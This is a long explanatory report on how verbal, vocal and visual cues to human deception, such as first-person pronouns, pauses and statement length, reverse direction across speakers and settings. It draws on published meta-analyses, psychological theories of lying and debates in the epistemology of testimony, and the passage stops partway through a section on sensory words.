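# Why cues to deception reverse direction across speakers and settings

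## What a cue to deception is and what it means for one to reverse

A cue to deception is an observable feature of speech, writing or behaviour that differs, on average, between lies and truths. Familiar candidates include averted eyes, a higher voice and a lack of detail. Psychologists have run experiments on such cues since the 1940s, and the philosopher Graham reports in *Deception detection research* that there were more than 1,250 peer-reviewed articles on deception by 2019. Most of the cues are weak, and some seem to be associated with lying in one group of people but with telling the truth in another.

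First-person pronouns such as "I" are an example of a cue that reverses. For *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (2017), Taylor, Larner and colleagues asked 320 people in north-west England to write one genuine and one invented statement for a partner, who would try to identify the invented one. White British participants used fewer first-person pronouns when they lied, and Black African participants used more. (The paper's results section calls the second group North African, but more than half of its members came from Zimbabwe.) The differences were small, but anyone who had learned from the White British statements that fewer first-person pronouns suggest a lie would have applied the cue in the wrong direction to the Black African statements.

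### Lies, ground truth and moderators

In this report, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a sincere-sounding defence of an opinion the speaker rejects is one, even though the opinion may not concern a matter of fact. Half of the participants in the pronoun study told lies of this kind. Some researchers use a broader definition. In a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, which Graham recounts, people recorded anything they had done to mislead someone, including gestures.

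To find out whether a feature differs between lies and truths, a researcher needs some way other than the feature itself to know which statements were lies. This independent knowledge is called the ground truth. Laboratory experiments mostly provide it, because the experimenter tells people when to lie, but it can still be imperfect. Taylor and colleagues, for example, asked for complete fabrications but could not check whether anyone had instead told a true story with a small lie in it.

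The difficulty is worse outside the laboratory. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, statistically combined the results of 44 studies that had used computer programs to analyse the wording of lies and truths. She included statements from criminal cases only if evidence other than the court's verdict, such as physical evidence or a confession, showed who had lied. She still advised caution because a statement's wording may have influenced the outcome of the case. If a court disbelieves a witness for being vague and a researcher then classifies the statement as a lie, vagueness will look like a valid cue even if it isn't.

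A moderator is a feature of the speaker, the lie or the setting that a cue's effect varies with. In the pronoun study, cultural background is a moderator, and so is the subject of the lie, because the pattern appeared in lies about experiences but not in lies about opinions. Hauch tested many others, including how much the speaker wanted to be believed and whether people spoke, typed or wrote by hand.

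Cues also differ in the channel that carries them. Visual cues include gaze and gestures. Vocal cues, which psychologists often call paraverbal, are in the sound of speech, such as its pitch, pauses and speed. Verbal cues are in the words themselves and are the only ones that remain in a transcript. A program can count some verbal cues, but others need a human judge, who might rate how well a statement sets its events in a time and place.

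### Counting words by category

The best-known of these programs is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). It has more than 100 word lists, each meant to reflect a psychological category. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares every word of a text with the lists and reports matches as a percentage of all the words.

For example, the sentences "I left my keys at the office on Friday. My sister drove me back and she waited in the car" contain 20 words. Four are first-person pronouns ("I", "my", "my", "me"), so the text scores 20% in that category. "She" gives it 5% for third-person pronouns and "sister" gives it 5% for family, and all these scores would be the same if the story were false.

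Percentages correct for differences in length. The true statements in the pronoun study averaged 157 words and the invented ones 139, so raw counts for almost any category of word would have been lower in the lies. But a percentage can also mislead. If the speaker in the example adds ten words about the traffic, none of them a first-person pronoun, the score drops from 20% to 13% even though the number of first-person pronouns stays the same.

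The program also miscounts. "Mad" is on the anger list, so "he's mad for her" counts as anger. LIWC's makers reply that such errors seldom matter in a long text, where the other words will outweigh them, and they advise some scepticism about texts of fewer than 25 to 50 words. Hunter and Grant were more critical in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, after checking the program's coding by hand on a small sample of online posts by eight users. In the worst categories, precision (the share of flagged words that belonged in the category) was only 49.6%, or recall (the share of the category's words that the program found) was only 41.7%. Such errors mostly just make a cue harder to detect if they are equally common in lies and truths, but if they affect one group's vocabulary more, they could make a cue look different between groups whose behaviour is the same.

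Counting is crude, but it can tell liars from truth-tellers better than chance. In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues used it on five sets of statements and classified speakers correctly 67% of the time when the topic stayed the same, and 61% overall.

### The size of a cue and its sign

Researchers express the strength of a cue as an effect size, *d*. To calculate it, they subtract the cue's average in truths from its average in lies, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual statements spread around their average. Suppose first-person pronouns make up 8% of the words in lies and 10% in truths, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then *d* is (8 − 10)/4, or −0.5.

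The minus sign depends on a convention that differs between published meta-analyses. DePaulo and colleagues, in their much-cited 2003 synthesis of cues, subtracted truths from lies, as in the example. Hauch did the opposite, so the same finding would be +0.5 in her tables. (She used Hedges's *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.) A reader who compares the two without noticing this will see many reversals that aren't real. The names of cues can cause the same mistake, since "detail" with a negative sign and "lack of detail" with a positive one are the same result. From here on, a positive *d* means that the cue is more frequent in lies, and figures published the other way round appear with the sign changed.

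A cue can differ on average between lies and truths and still be little help in judging a single statement. Graham compares cues with height. Men are taller than women on average, but the taller of two people is not necessarily a man. If anything, this comparison overstates how informative cues are. Men and women differ in height by roughly two standard deviations, so in a pair with one of each, the man is taller about nine times in ten. With a *d* of 0.2 and bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen lie scores higher on the cue than a randomly chosen truth 56% of the time.

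### Four kinds of inconsistency

When two studies of a cue disagree, people tend to call the cue inconsistent without distinguishing among the four situations that word can describe.

The cue may be unrelated to deception in every setting. This is probably true of eye contact, whose validity the psychologist Timothy Levine, quoted by Graham, puts at zero. Individual studies of such a cue will still find small positive or negative effects, none of which means much.

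The effect may also be real but weaker in one group than another, say −0.5 among students and −0.1 among prisoners. A rule learned from the students then helps little with the prisoners, but it does no harm because the effect is still in the same direction.

A cue reverses when its true effect changes sign, for instance from −0.3 to +0.3. A rule learned in one setting then does worse than chance in the other.

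The last possibility is that the true effect is the same in both settings and the observed effects differ by chance. This happens often with weak cues. If a cue has a true *d* of 0.1 everywhere and each study compares 40 liars with 40 truth-tellers, about a third of the studies will find a negative effect, and two studies picked at random will have results with opposite signs 44% of the time.

Showing that a cue reverses takes stronger evidence than showing that it varies. The effect has to be reliably below zero in one group and reliably above zero in another. The main test in the pronoun study was whether the difference between lies and truths changed across four cultural groups, and it would also have detected a change if the cue had only weakened from one group to the next.

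A difference in baseline can be mistaken for a reversal. If one group says "I" twice as often as another whether or not its members are lying, anyone who applies the same cut-off to both will misjudge one of the groups, but the cue has not reversed. Levine found a similar difference between individuals. Some people in his experiments came across as shifty and others as sincere whether or not they were telling the truth, so their manner was not a cue to whether they were lying.

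### A cue as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a listener's estimate of the probability that a statement is a lie. It is the frequency of the observation among lies divided by its frequency among truths. If the ratio is above 1, the observation is evidence of a lie. If it is below 1, the observation is evidence of truth, and if it is exactly 1, the observation is evidence of neither.

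The table uses invented figures for two groups of speakers. The listener starts out thinking that one statement in five is a lie, then observes a high rate of first-person pronouns.

| Speakers | Lies with a high rate | Truths with a high rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 14% |
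| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 | 20% |

The last column is the starting probability converted to odds (20% is 1 to 4), multiplied by the likelihood ratio and converted back to a probability. The same observation raises suspicion of a speaker from group A and lowers it for one from group B. A listener who treats every statement with a high rate as a lie and every statement with a low rate as true will judge 60% of group A's statements correctly and 40% of group B's.

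In the bottom row, the cue disappears. Researchers who mixed the groups would find no effect and might advise everyone to ignore pronouns, even though pronouns are informative for any speaker whose group is known. Being fairly sure of the group helps only a little. If the listener is 70% sure that the speaker belongs to group A, and lying is equally common in both groups, the likelihood ratio is about 1.17.

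For a cue measured on a scale, *d* determines the likelihood ratio once the shape of the distributions is known. If lies and truths both follow bell curves of the same width, a statement that scores *z* standard deviations above the average truth has a likelihood ratio of $e^{dz - d^2/2}$. At *z* = 1, a *d* of 0.2 gives 1.20 and a *d* of −0.2 gives 0.80. If lies and truths were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a lie becomes 55% in the first case and 45% in the second. A weak cue that reverses therefore does limited harm to a single judgement, but the harm grows when someone applies the same rule to thousands of statements or combines many cues that have reversed together.

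### Why philosophers of testimony care

Epistemologists of testimony study how people learn from what others tell them, and several have assumed that listeners can detect insincerity. Elizabeth Fricker relied on this assumption most. In her 1994 paper "Against Gullibility" and in later work, she requires a hearer to monitor the speaker for signs of lying. Monitoring is supposed to keep the hearer from being fooled too often and to provide a reason for trusting the speaker that does not rest on the speaker's word. Her opponents, the anti-reductionists, doubt that hearers generally have such a reason, or that they need one.

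Graham argues that the monitoring cannot work because it depends on a false folk theory, which holds that lying causes guilt and fear, that these show in the liar's behaviour, and that listeners notice. The theory is popular. In a survey across 75 countries, 63.7% of people volunteered that liars avert their gaze. But when Bond and DePaulo pooled the judgements of 24,483 people in 2006, accuracy was about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. When Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, 2% mentioned the liar's behaviour. Far more had heard from a third party or found physical evidence.

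Fricker has objected that people who lie on an experimenter's instructions have nothing to feel guilty or afraid about. Graham's best answer is an experiment by Levine in which nobody was told to lie. Students played a quiz for money, the experimenter was called away, and a planted partner suggested looking up the answers. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it afterwards. Other students who watched recordings correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. Fricker can also appeal to other grounds for trust, such as a speaker's track record. Graham accepts these as reasons but points out that they often depend on earlier testimony and are not always available.

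Hartwig and Bond, in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, whatever they say about eye contact, and that their accuracy at detecting lies is low mainly because the cues are weak. Graham's argument is about manner (face, body and voice), so it leaves open how much the wording of a statement gives away.

A cue that reverses from speaker to speaker can average out to nothing and still be informative to someone who knows the speaker well. That seems to offer Fricker little help, however. In Bond and DePaulo's results, long-term acquaintances also scored within a few points of 50%. A listener who relied on such a cue would also need to know whether hesitation suggests lying or honesty in this particular person, whereas Fricker's monitoring, which she likens to perception, was not meant to depend on knowledge of that person's past lies.

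## Theories of how lying changes speech, and where they predict opposite signs

A listener who knew why lying changes speech might be able to predict whether a cue will increase or decrease when a new speaker lies, without having heard that person lie before. Psychologists have been proposing reasons since at least the 1960s, but most of their theories involve more than one process, and two processes can push the same cue in opposite directions.

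### Leakage

In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) distinguished two ways a lie can fail. Leakage reveals the information the liar is hiding, as when a smiling patient tears at a fingernail. A deception clue, such as a smile that lasts too long, suggests only that the person is hiding something.

Ekman and Friesen's theory is about the body and depends on feedback from other people. People watch faces, comment on them and hold one another responsible for their expressions, so everyone learns to control the face. Hardly anyone remarks on feet, so a liar controls the face and neglects the legs. They therefore expected the legs and feet to give away the most and the face the least, apart from expressions too brief for most observers to notice.

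To illustrate this, Ekman and Friesen showed observers silent films of psychiatric patients who seemed to be concealing symptoms from others or from themselves. Some observers saw only the patient's head and others only her body. Of the 27 who saw one patient's head, 70% described her as cheerful and 18% as tense. Of the 28 who saw her body, 11% described her as cheerful and 68% as tense. These results fit the theory, but without the same comparison for a patient who had nothing to hide, it is hard to know whether bodies simply look tenser than faces. Ekman and Friesen said the films did not test the theory directly.

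Eye contact and hand movements can each increase or decrease when someone lies. Liars may make unusually little eye contact out of guilt or fear, or unusually much to seem candid. They may scratch and pick at themselves because deceiving makes them uncomfortable, or they may forget the self-touching and illustrative gestures that normally accompany sincere speech.

Ekman and Friesen expected skilled liars to show no cues. They attributed this skill in actors and dancers to training with constant feedback on their movements. They found successful diplomats and used-car salesmen harder to explain, and suggested practice, personality or a lack of guilt without choosing between them. They also thought that leakage from the hands and legs might fade as people read about it, since it should be easy to stop once noticed.

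### Arousal, emotion, effort and control

In 1981 Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal extended the leakage hypothesis with a list of four possible causes: arousal, negative emotion, mental effort and attempted control. These causes can affect one another. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* gives the example of high stakes making a liar afraid, which raises arousal and so affects behaviour. Arousal should raise the pitch of the liar's voice, and guilt or fear should lead the liar to use more negative words.

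Researchers have worked out the effort account in the most detail. A truth-teller can usually recall an experience with little effort. A liar has to build a story from general knowledge of how such events go, keep it consistent with whatever the listener may know, hold back the truth and watch the listener's reaction. These extra tasks should make liars start later and pause more. Hauch also predicted that liars' stories would be shorter, with a less varied vocabulary, fewer words such as "but" and "except", and more writing errors.

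Sporer and Schwandt (2006), in *Paraverbal indicators of deception*, pooled studies of vocal cues and concluded that a model based on working memory might explain the results best. But many of the effects varied with preparation, motivation and what the lie was about, so effort alone is unlikely to explain them. Much of the other support is indirect. Experimenters have given speakers extra tasks and found that cues became clearer, but as Hauch points out, making a task harder doesn't measure the mental processes that are supposed to produce the cue.

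Trying to control one's speech has the opposite effect on pauses. A liar who believes that hesitation sounds dishonest will try to answer promptly. If this works, the liar pauses about as much as a truth-teller, or less if they overdo it. But control takes effort, so trying to sound fluent may itself cause hesitation. In 1989, DePaulo and Kirkendol proposed that strong motivation should improve a liar's words but impair their nonverbal behaviour. Experiments have since tested this hypothesis.

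### Lying as self-presentation

Truthful people also control their behaviour. Honest job applicants, for example, try to look competent. DePaulo's *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (1992) stresses that people rarely leave their expressions wholly unregulated around others, even if the control is unconscious or unsuccessful.

In DePaulo's later account, liars embrace their claims less fully than truth-tellers do. They may have moral scruples or be less invested in what they are saying. They are also less able to take their credibility for granted, so they may edit themselves more. Lies should then sound less forthcoming, less involved and less certain. Hauch therefore predicted that lies would contain fewer words like "always" and more like "maybe".

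A liar who knows that uncertainty looks bad could add expressions of certainty, which would reverse the cue. Hauch doubts that many do. Certainty came up in few of the around ten published reports on the strategies that liars and truth-tellers use to be convincing, and where it did, it was generally as common among truth-tellers as among liars. These reports are reasonable evidence about deliberate strategies, but not about habits that liars don't notice in themselves.

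### Lying as conversation

In Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, liars also respond to the listener. They look for signs of suspicion and adjust their behaviour, though they can't control all of it. A cue could therefore change sign within one conversation if a liar begins more stiffly than a truth-teller would and then overcompensates after noticing doubt.

This requires liars to notice that they are under suspicion. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues paired friends and strangers for interviews. One person lied or told the truth, and the other had been led to be highly, moderately or not at all suspicious. Participants perceived suspicion when it was present.

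The kind of lie should matter too. In *Interpersonal deception*, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues compared falsification, equivocation and concealment because they expected each to involve a different strategy and pattern of behaviour. This could reverse a cue such as length. Someone inventing an alibi may need more words than an honest person who was at home all evening, but someone concealing an affair can say less than an honest person by leaving out part of the weekend.

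The theory helps explain a result that doesn't fit the effort account. In *On lying and being lied to* (2008), Hancock and colleagues analysed 242 transcripts of typed, real-time conversations and found that liars used more words than truth-tellers, and more words for seeing, touching and other senses. Hauch had predicted that lies would be shorter, especially in writing, which places more demands on working memory than speech. Perhaps liars in a conversation elaborate to convince a partner who can respond. The partners did change their behaviour when they were being lied to, although they didn't know it. But this explains the result after the fact, and liars who wrote less could also have been adapting to their partners.

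### Real and invented memories

Reality monitoring began as a theory of how people distinguish their memories of real events from their memories of dreams and fantasies. In Johnson and Raye's 1981 model, a memory of a real event contains more detail about sights, sounds, places and times, while a memory of an imagined event has traces of the thinking that produced it. Later researchers applied the model to other people's stories, assuming that liars imagine the events they invent.

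Lies should then contain fewer words for perceptions, places and times and fewer specifics in general. In Hauch's example, a truth-teller says "I took every short cut to get to work" and a liar says "I went to work." The difference should be smaller if the liar borrows a real experience and changes the date, since the real memory includes sights and sounds. Hauch still expects something to be missing, because the liar has altered the context.

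If inventing a story shows in speech, lies should contain more words about thinking. Research on autobiographical memory suggests the opposite. People retrieve a personal memory through other memories, which they often mention: "I know it was a Thursday because I'd just come from choir." On this view, words like "know" and "because" should be more common in true accounts.

Hauch reviewed mixed evidence before making her own prediction. In a 2008 review by Vrij, 14 of 19 studies found no difference in references to mental operations. Elsewhere, some studies found more in lies and others found more in truths. She sided with the memory researchers and predicted fewer in lies, partly because stories with many such references also tend to contain spontaneous corrections and admissions of doubt, which forensic psychologists regard as signs of truth. Her pooled results also showed fewer references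 to thinking in lies.

Both theories could still be right about different sentences. A speaker who says "I must have parked behind the shop, I think" is reconstructing what probably happened, while one who says "I think of that shop whenever I hear the song" is connecting one memory with another. A word-category count puts both uses of "think" in the same category. If one study's liars do a lot of reconstructing and another study's truth-tellers do a lot of connecting, that category will have opposite signs in the two studies.

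### Distancing

Pennebaker, who worked on *Lying Words*, says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011) that liars avoid "I" because they are "psychologically distancing themselves". He adds that they avoid prepositions and conjunctions, which mark complex language. The liars in Hancock and colleagues' conversations wrote more, but they also used fewer pronouns for themselves and more for other people, as distancing predicts.

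Hauch reasons that people organise memories of their experiences around themselves, so truth-tellers should say "I" often. But she notes that this tendency may hold only for favourable outcomes and may reverse for bad ones. In a 1976 study by Cialdini and colleagues, students said "we won" after their university's team had won and "they lost" after it had lost.

A truthful speaker may therefore have a motive for distance as well. Someone who honestly describes causing an accident could avoid "I", while someone who falsely claims to have rescued a passenger has a reason to use it. Hauch nevertheless predicted that liars would distance themselves most when the event was negative, because they would feel worse about it. Her two arguments lead to opposite predictions for the same events, and the idea of distancing gives no way to choose between them. Nor does it explain why the Black African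 participants in Taylor and colleagues' study used more first-person pronouns when they lied.

The table shows how the theories conflict over individual cues.

| Cue | Why it might be more frequent in lies | Why it might be less frequent in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Inventing a story takes effort | The liar has rehearsed or tries not to hesitate |
| Eye contact | The liar imitates candour | The liar feels guilt or fear |
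| Sensory words | The liar adds detail to convince a listener | The liar has no real perceptions to recall |
| Words about thinking | Invention leaves traces of reasoning | Truth-tellers mention how they remember |
| First-person pronouns | The lie is flattering and the truth embarrassing | The liar avoids taking ownership |
| Present-tense verbs | The liar describes a routine to avoid describing one occasion | Truth-tellers relive the event as they tell it |

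### When opposing processes change the sign

Liars can begin answering sooner than truth-tellers if rehearsal saves more time than the effort of lying adds. In a toy model with invented numbers, a truth-teller takes 1.00 second to begin answering a question, the effort of lying adds 0.30 seconds, and rehearsal saves 0.45 seconds. An unpractised liar therefore begins after 1.30 seconds, and a practised liar after 1.00 + 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.85 seconds, which is 0.15 seconds sooner than the truth-teller. If the standard deviation of answering times is 0.5 seconds, the effect size *d* is +0.6 for unpractised liars and −0.3 for practised ones.

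A moderator that only removes the cause of a cue can weaken the cue to zero, but it can't reverse it. If rehearsal just removed the extra effort of lying, for example, it could save at most the 0.30 seconds that effort adds, and a practised liar would answer only as quickly as a truth-teller. To answer sooner, the liar must also skip something that the truth-teller still has to do, such as searching memory.

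For the general case, let *u* stand for everything that raises the cue and *v* for everything that lowers it, with subscripts for liars (L) and truth-tellers (T). If these influences simply add up, the difference between lies and truths is

$$\Delta = (u_L - u_T) - (v_L - v_T)$$

A cue is more frequent in lies when lying strengthens the influences that raise its frequency more than those that lower it. The cue reverses direction in settings where lying strengthens the lowering influences more. The standard deviation affects the magnitude of *d* but not its sign.

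If a liar has completed a fraction *r* of the rehearsal and the time saved is proportional to *r*, the difference is 0.30 − 0.45*r* seconds, which is zero when *r* is two-thirds. The same formula gives the average difference for a group in which a fraction *r* of the liars are fully practised and the rest haven't practised at all. When two-thirds are fully practised, the average difference is zero, although no liar in the group answers at the truth-teller's speed.

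### When the truth-tellers change

A cue can also reverse when truth-tellers change their behaviour and liars do not. Suppose that truth-tellers who fear disbelief check each answer before giving it and now take 1.40 seconds to begin. The unpractised liar still takes 1.30, so *d* changes from +0.6 to −0.2. Preparation by truth-tellers can restore the original direction. If an honest witness rehearses as thoroughly as the practised liar and also saves 0.45 seconds, the witness begins after 0.55 seconds, and the liar is again 0.30 seconds slower.

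DePaulo's account gives a reason to expect this outside the laboratory. It contrasts liars with truth-tellers who take their credibility for granted. An innocent suspect under interrogation can't do that, and may be as frightened as a guilty one and may edit every sentence before saying it.

The age of a memory could also matter. Hauch cites research showing that the unpleasant feelings attached to a memory fade faster than pleasant ones. A truthful account of a burglary might therefore contain fewer negative emotion words a year later than the next morning, while a liar's idea of how upset to sound may not change. If so, negative words could be a sign of truth in fresh accounts and of lying in old ones.

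An effect size doesn't show whether liars or truth-tellers changed, so researchers need to report each group's average in each setting. Burgoon and colleagues' design allows this comparison because both liars and truth-tellers faced suspicious and unsuspicious interviewers. The results could also depend on which people are among the liars, particularly if, as Levine has argued, a few transparent liars produce most of the visible cues.

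### Does a theory that allows both signs predict anything?

A theory that includes both effort and control can explain liars pausing more, because lying takes effort, or pausing less, because they are controlling their speech. A critic could fairly object that no result would count against such a theory.

This flexibility can be misleading. In Hauch's data, the average of 1,093 effects of linguistic cues was 0.01, but their average size regardless of sign was 0.26. Someone willing to accept either sign could count all of that 0.26 as support, but much of it could be noise. If no cue had any effect and every study compared 40 liars with 40 truth-tellers, the average size regardless of sign would still be about 0.18.

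Hauch addressed this by specifying a direction for each cue on theoretical grounds. She could connect 50 of her 79 cues with one of her research questions and treated the other 29 separately. For words about thinking, she had to choose between two theories, so she could no longer count a result in either direction as a success. But predicting the same direction for a cue in every setting doesn't allow for real reversals. A cue that reversed would average out near zero and look like a failed prediction. Her predictions about moderators don't solve this problem because they mostly concerned where an effect would be larger or smaller.

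Researchers can test a theory of reversals by measuring the opposing processes separately, before they look at the lies they want to predict. In the toy model, they could estimate how much lying slows answers by comparing unpractised liars with unpractised truth-tellers. They could estimate how much rehearsal speeds answers up by having people recite memorised answers that everyone knows to be fictional. If rehearsal made answers 0.20 seconds faster, the model would predict that practised liars are still 0.10 seconds slower than truth-tellers, and a finding that they were faster would count against the model.

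The researchers would also have to specify in advance how much practice a liar needs to count as practised, whether "um" counts as the start of an answer, and whether the truth-tellers have rehearsed or have reason to fear disbelief. Otherwise, they could explain away a failed prediction by changing one of these afterwards.

The theory predicts the direction of a change even without good estimates of the two quantities. More rehearsal should make liars faster relative to unrehearsed truth-tellers, whether or not they overtake them. An unexpected question should bring the delay back, because liars have no prepared answer to it. If practised liars answered unexpected questions just as quickly, something other than a prepared answer would have to explain their speed.

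Ekman and Friesen's claim about eye contact doesn't yet meet this standard, because it is consistent with liars either looking away or staring. The claim would meet it if someone measured each liar's guilt and wish to appear candid before the interview, then used those measurements to predict who would look away and who would stare.

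## What the meta-analyses found across settings

A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same cue into one average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. It can also average the studies from each setting separately. In the published meta-analyses, several cues have a positive average in one setting and a negative average in another, though most of the averages are small and some come from few studies.

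Much of the later work starts from DePaulo and colleagues' 2003 synthesis. They collected 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples of people. For the 88 cues with enough estimates, the median effect size (*d*), ignoring the direction of each effect, was 0.10. With a *d* of 0.10, a randomly chosen lie scores higher on the cue than a randomly chosen truth 53% of the time.

A few cues had much larger effects than that, but often on little evidence. Liars seemed less cooperative than truth-tellers (−0.66, from three estimates) and admitted less often that they couldn't remember something (−0.42, from five estimates). Their answers were about as long as truth-tellers' (−0.03, from 49 estimates). The simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power can make a cue's effect look much larger than it is.

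### Fluency and eye contact

DePaulo and colleagues compared studies in which speakers had an incentive to be believed with studies in which they had none. Without an incentive, liars on average had slightly more speech disturbances, such as stutters and abandoned sentences, than truth-tellers did (0.13). They also had slightly more filled pauses, such as "um" (0.09), and made slightly more eye contact (0.09). With an incentive, liars on average had slightly fewer speech disturbances (−0.10) and filled pauses (−0.13) than truth-tellers did, and made slightly less eye contact (−0.15).

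Most of these averages were not significantly different from zero, so the cues may have weakened rather than reversed. For example, the true effect for speech disturbances might be 0.20 without an incentive and 0.00 with one.

No single process explains all three changes. Trying to control their behaviour could reduce liars' stutters and "ums", but it should also increase their eye contact. Guilt or fear could explain why motivated liars looked away, but not why they stumbled less. Hauch cites the eye contact result as a sign that motivated liars have less control over their visible behaviour than over their words. Citing Sporer and Schwandt's 2006 synthesis, she adds that they seem less able to control their vocal pitch and how long they take to answer.

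The effect for speech disturbances changed more when DePaulo and colleagues separated lies about transgressions (things the speaker had done wrong) from other lies. The average effect was 0.17 for other lies and −0.24 for lies about transgressions. If those were the true effects, a random liar would stumble more than a random truth-teller 55% of the time for other lies and 43% of the time for lies about transgressions.

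The folk theory predicts the opposite, since people who lie about wrongdoing have the most reason to feel guilty or afraid. Perhaps these liars choose their words more carefully, or truth-tellers stumble more when answering an accusation.

The results for incentives and transgressions also can't be treated as independent evidence. People who have done something wrong usually want to be believed, so some of the same studies may have contributed to both comparisons. And because the comparisons are between studies, speakers with an incentive may have differed from the others in their task, interviewer or preparation time.

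### Planning and the delay before an answer

A few researchers compared planned and unplanned lies within a single study, which removes many of the differences between studies. DePaulo and colleagues had four such estimates for response latency, the delay before a speaker begins to answer. Lying slowed speakers more when they had not planned the lie, and the two effect sizes differed by 0.20.

That supports the idea that planning saves liars time, but it doesn't show that planned lies come faster than truths. The effect could have fallen from 0.10 to −0.10, but it could equally have fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, which would leave liars slower than truth-tellers in both conditions.

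Planning is also a weaker form of preparation than practice. The speakers in these experiments had thought about what they would say, but there is no reason to assume they had told the same lie before. Hauch's synthesis of wording doesn't help here, because only eight of her 44 studies gave any information about preparation time. In four of the eight, the speakers had no time to prepare, and in the other four they had a little over a minute on average.

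### Length

Hauch's meta-analysis covered statements from 3,780 speakers, nearly all of them in English. On average, lies contained fewer words than truths, with an effect size of −0.24 across 42 studies. The 95% confidence interval was narrow, from −0.29 to −0.19, but individual studies ranged from −1.43, with lies much shorter than truths, to 1.25, with lies much longer. Her statistical model assumed that all the studies were estimating the same true effect. The interval therefore describes the average of these studies and is of little use for predicting the result of another study.

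Earlier meta-analyses had not found that lies were reliably shorter than truths. DePaulo and colleagues found no reliable effect for the length of answers, and Sporer and Schwandt found none for the number of words in eight studies or the duration of speech in 23. Hauch suggests that the results differ because the studies included different kinds of statement.

Her result for sentences is harder to reconcile with her result for words. In nine studies, lies contained more sentences than truths (0.33). Fewer words in more sentences should mean clearly shorter sentences, but average sentence length hardly differed (−0.05), presumably because the figures come from different sets of studies. Her closing discussion contradicts the sentence result by listing fewer sentences among the features of lies, so either that statement or the sign of the result is a mistake.

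In most settings, the effect of lying on word count changed in size but not direction. Lies were shorter when the event was negative (−0.54), but Hauch found no such difference for neutral events. The effect was −0.69 when two people talked face to face. It was −0.47 for speakers without special motivation, compared with −0.19 for moderately motivated speakers and −0.18 for highly motivated ones. It was also larger in handwriting (−0.33) and speech (−0.26) than in typing (−0.10). Hauch had expected the largest effects in writing, but typing seems to have weakened the effect. She suspects that people use the chance to edit what they type. She describes an experiment by Derrick and colleagues in which a program recorded people's keystrokes as they chatted with an automated interviewer. They took longer and made more edits when they lied.

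Two results suggest that length can reverse direction as a cue. In studies that used software built specifically to detect deception, lies contained more words than truths. These studies must have examined different kinds of statements from the others, as Hauch also suggests. The software itself can't explain the reversal, because any program that counts words correctly will get about the same total for the same text.

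The other result is an effect of 0.41 in conversations by computer, which Hauch mentions in the discussion without naming the cue. The effect is in the opposite direction from other conditions. Of the four cues listed just before it, only the number of words fits. Two of the others are counts of emotion words, which were already more frequent in face-to-face lies, so a reversed effect would have been negative. The same reasoning rules out the use of "I", which was already more frequent in lies when speakers had no interaction with anyone. Longer lies in conversations by computer would also match what Hancock and colleagues found in typed conversations.

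### First-person pronouns

The clearest reversals in Hauch's results involve the singular pronouns "I", "me" and "my". Liars used them less than truth-tellers did when the event was negative (−0.27) and more when it was neutral (0.25). Across all the studies, she found no significant difference, as one would expect if the two effects cancelled out.

Distancing accounts for only half of this. On Hauch's reasoning, the effect for neutral events should have been smaller but still negative.

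The results are different for first-person pronouns as a whole, which include "we", "us" and "our". Liars used fewer of them than truth-tellers about neutral events (−0.22) and roughly the same number about negative events (0.13). If the same studies had supplied both sets of figures, liars must have replaced "I" with "we" in stories about negative events and "we" with "I" in stories about neutral ones. Hauch finds the switch to "we" natural, because someone who describes a misdeed may prefer to share the responsibility. But some researchers count "I" separately and others count only the total, so the two sets of figures may describe different speakers.

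The effect for singular pronouns also changed direction with the amount of interaction. Liars used them less than truth-tellers in face-to-face exchanges (−0.34) and significantly more when they only responded to written or spoken instructions (0.22). This may be the same reversal as the one between negative and neutral events. A suspect answering questions about a theft is talking to someone and describing something negative, while a student writing about a dull task is doing neither. Hauch checked how her moderators overlapped and left out comparisons with too few studies, but still warns that grouping studies this way often confuses one moderator with another.

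What the lie is about also matters. For all first-person pronouns together, the difference between lies and truths was largest when people described an attitude they didn't hold (−0.31). Hauch points out that people can hardly tell a story about themselves in English, true or false, without saying "I", but they can state a false opinion without mentioning themselves. In Spanish, the verb form often makes the pronoun unnecessary, so the cue might not work there at all. Hauch couldn't test this because only four studies were in languages other than English.

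Her handling of outliers affects how many reversals she could find. For each cue, she removed studies whose results were far from the rest, up to a limit of 15% of the results. The overall effect for first-person pronouns, −0.14, reached significance only after she removed a 2009 thesis by Brunet about children's true and invented reports of stressful and ordinary events. The children used far more first-person pronouns when they lied (1.63). Three of the four studies of children in the synthesis were outliers, though not for the same cues. Removing outliers stops a few unusual results from dominating an average, but if a cue does reverse in children, it also removes the evidence for the reversal.

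The link between lying and pronouns for other people changed direction between two versions of the same research project. *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2012), a preliminary analysis of 13 studies that had used LIWC, found that liars referred to others less than truth-tellers did (−0.14, from ten studies). The full synthesis, three years later, found that liars used slightly more second-person and third-person pronouns (0.10). The two categories may not cover exactly the same words, but anyone using the first result as a rule for detecting lies would have had to reverse it after the second.

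### Words for the senses and for time

On average, Hauch found fewer sensory words in lies, as reality monitoring predicts, but the difference was tiny (−0.06).

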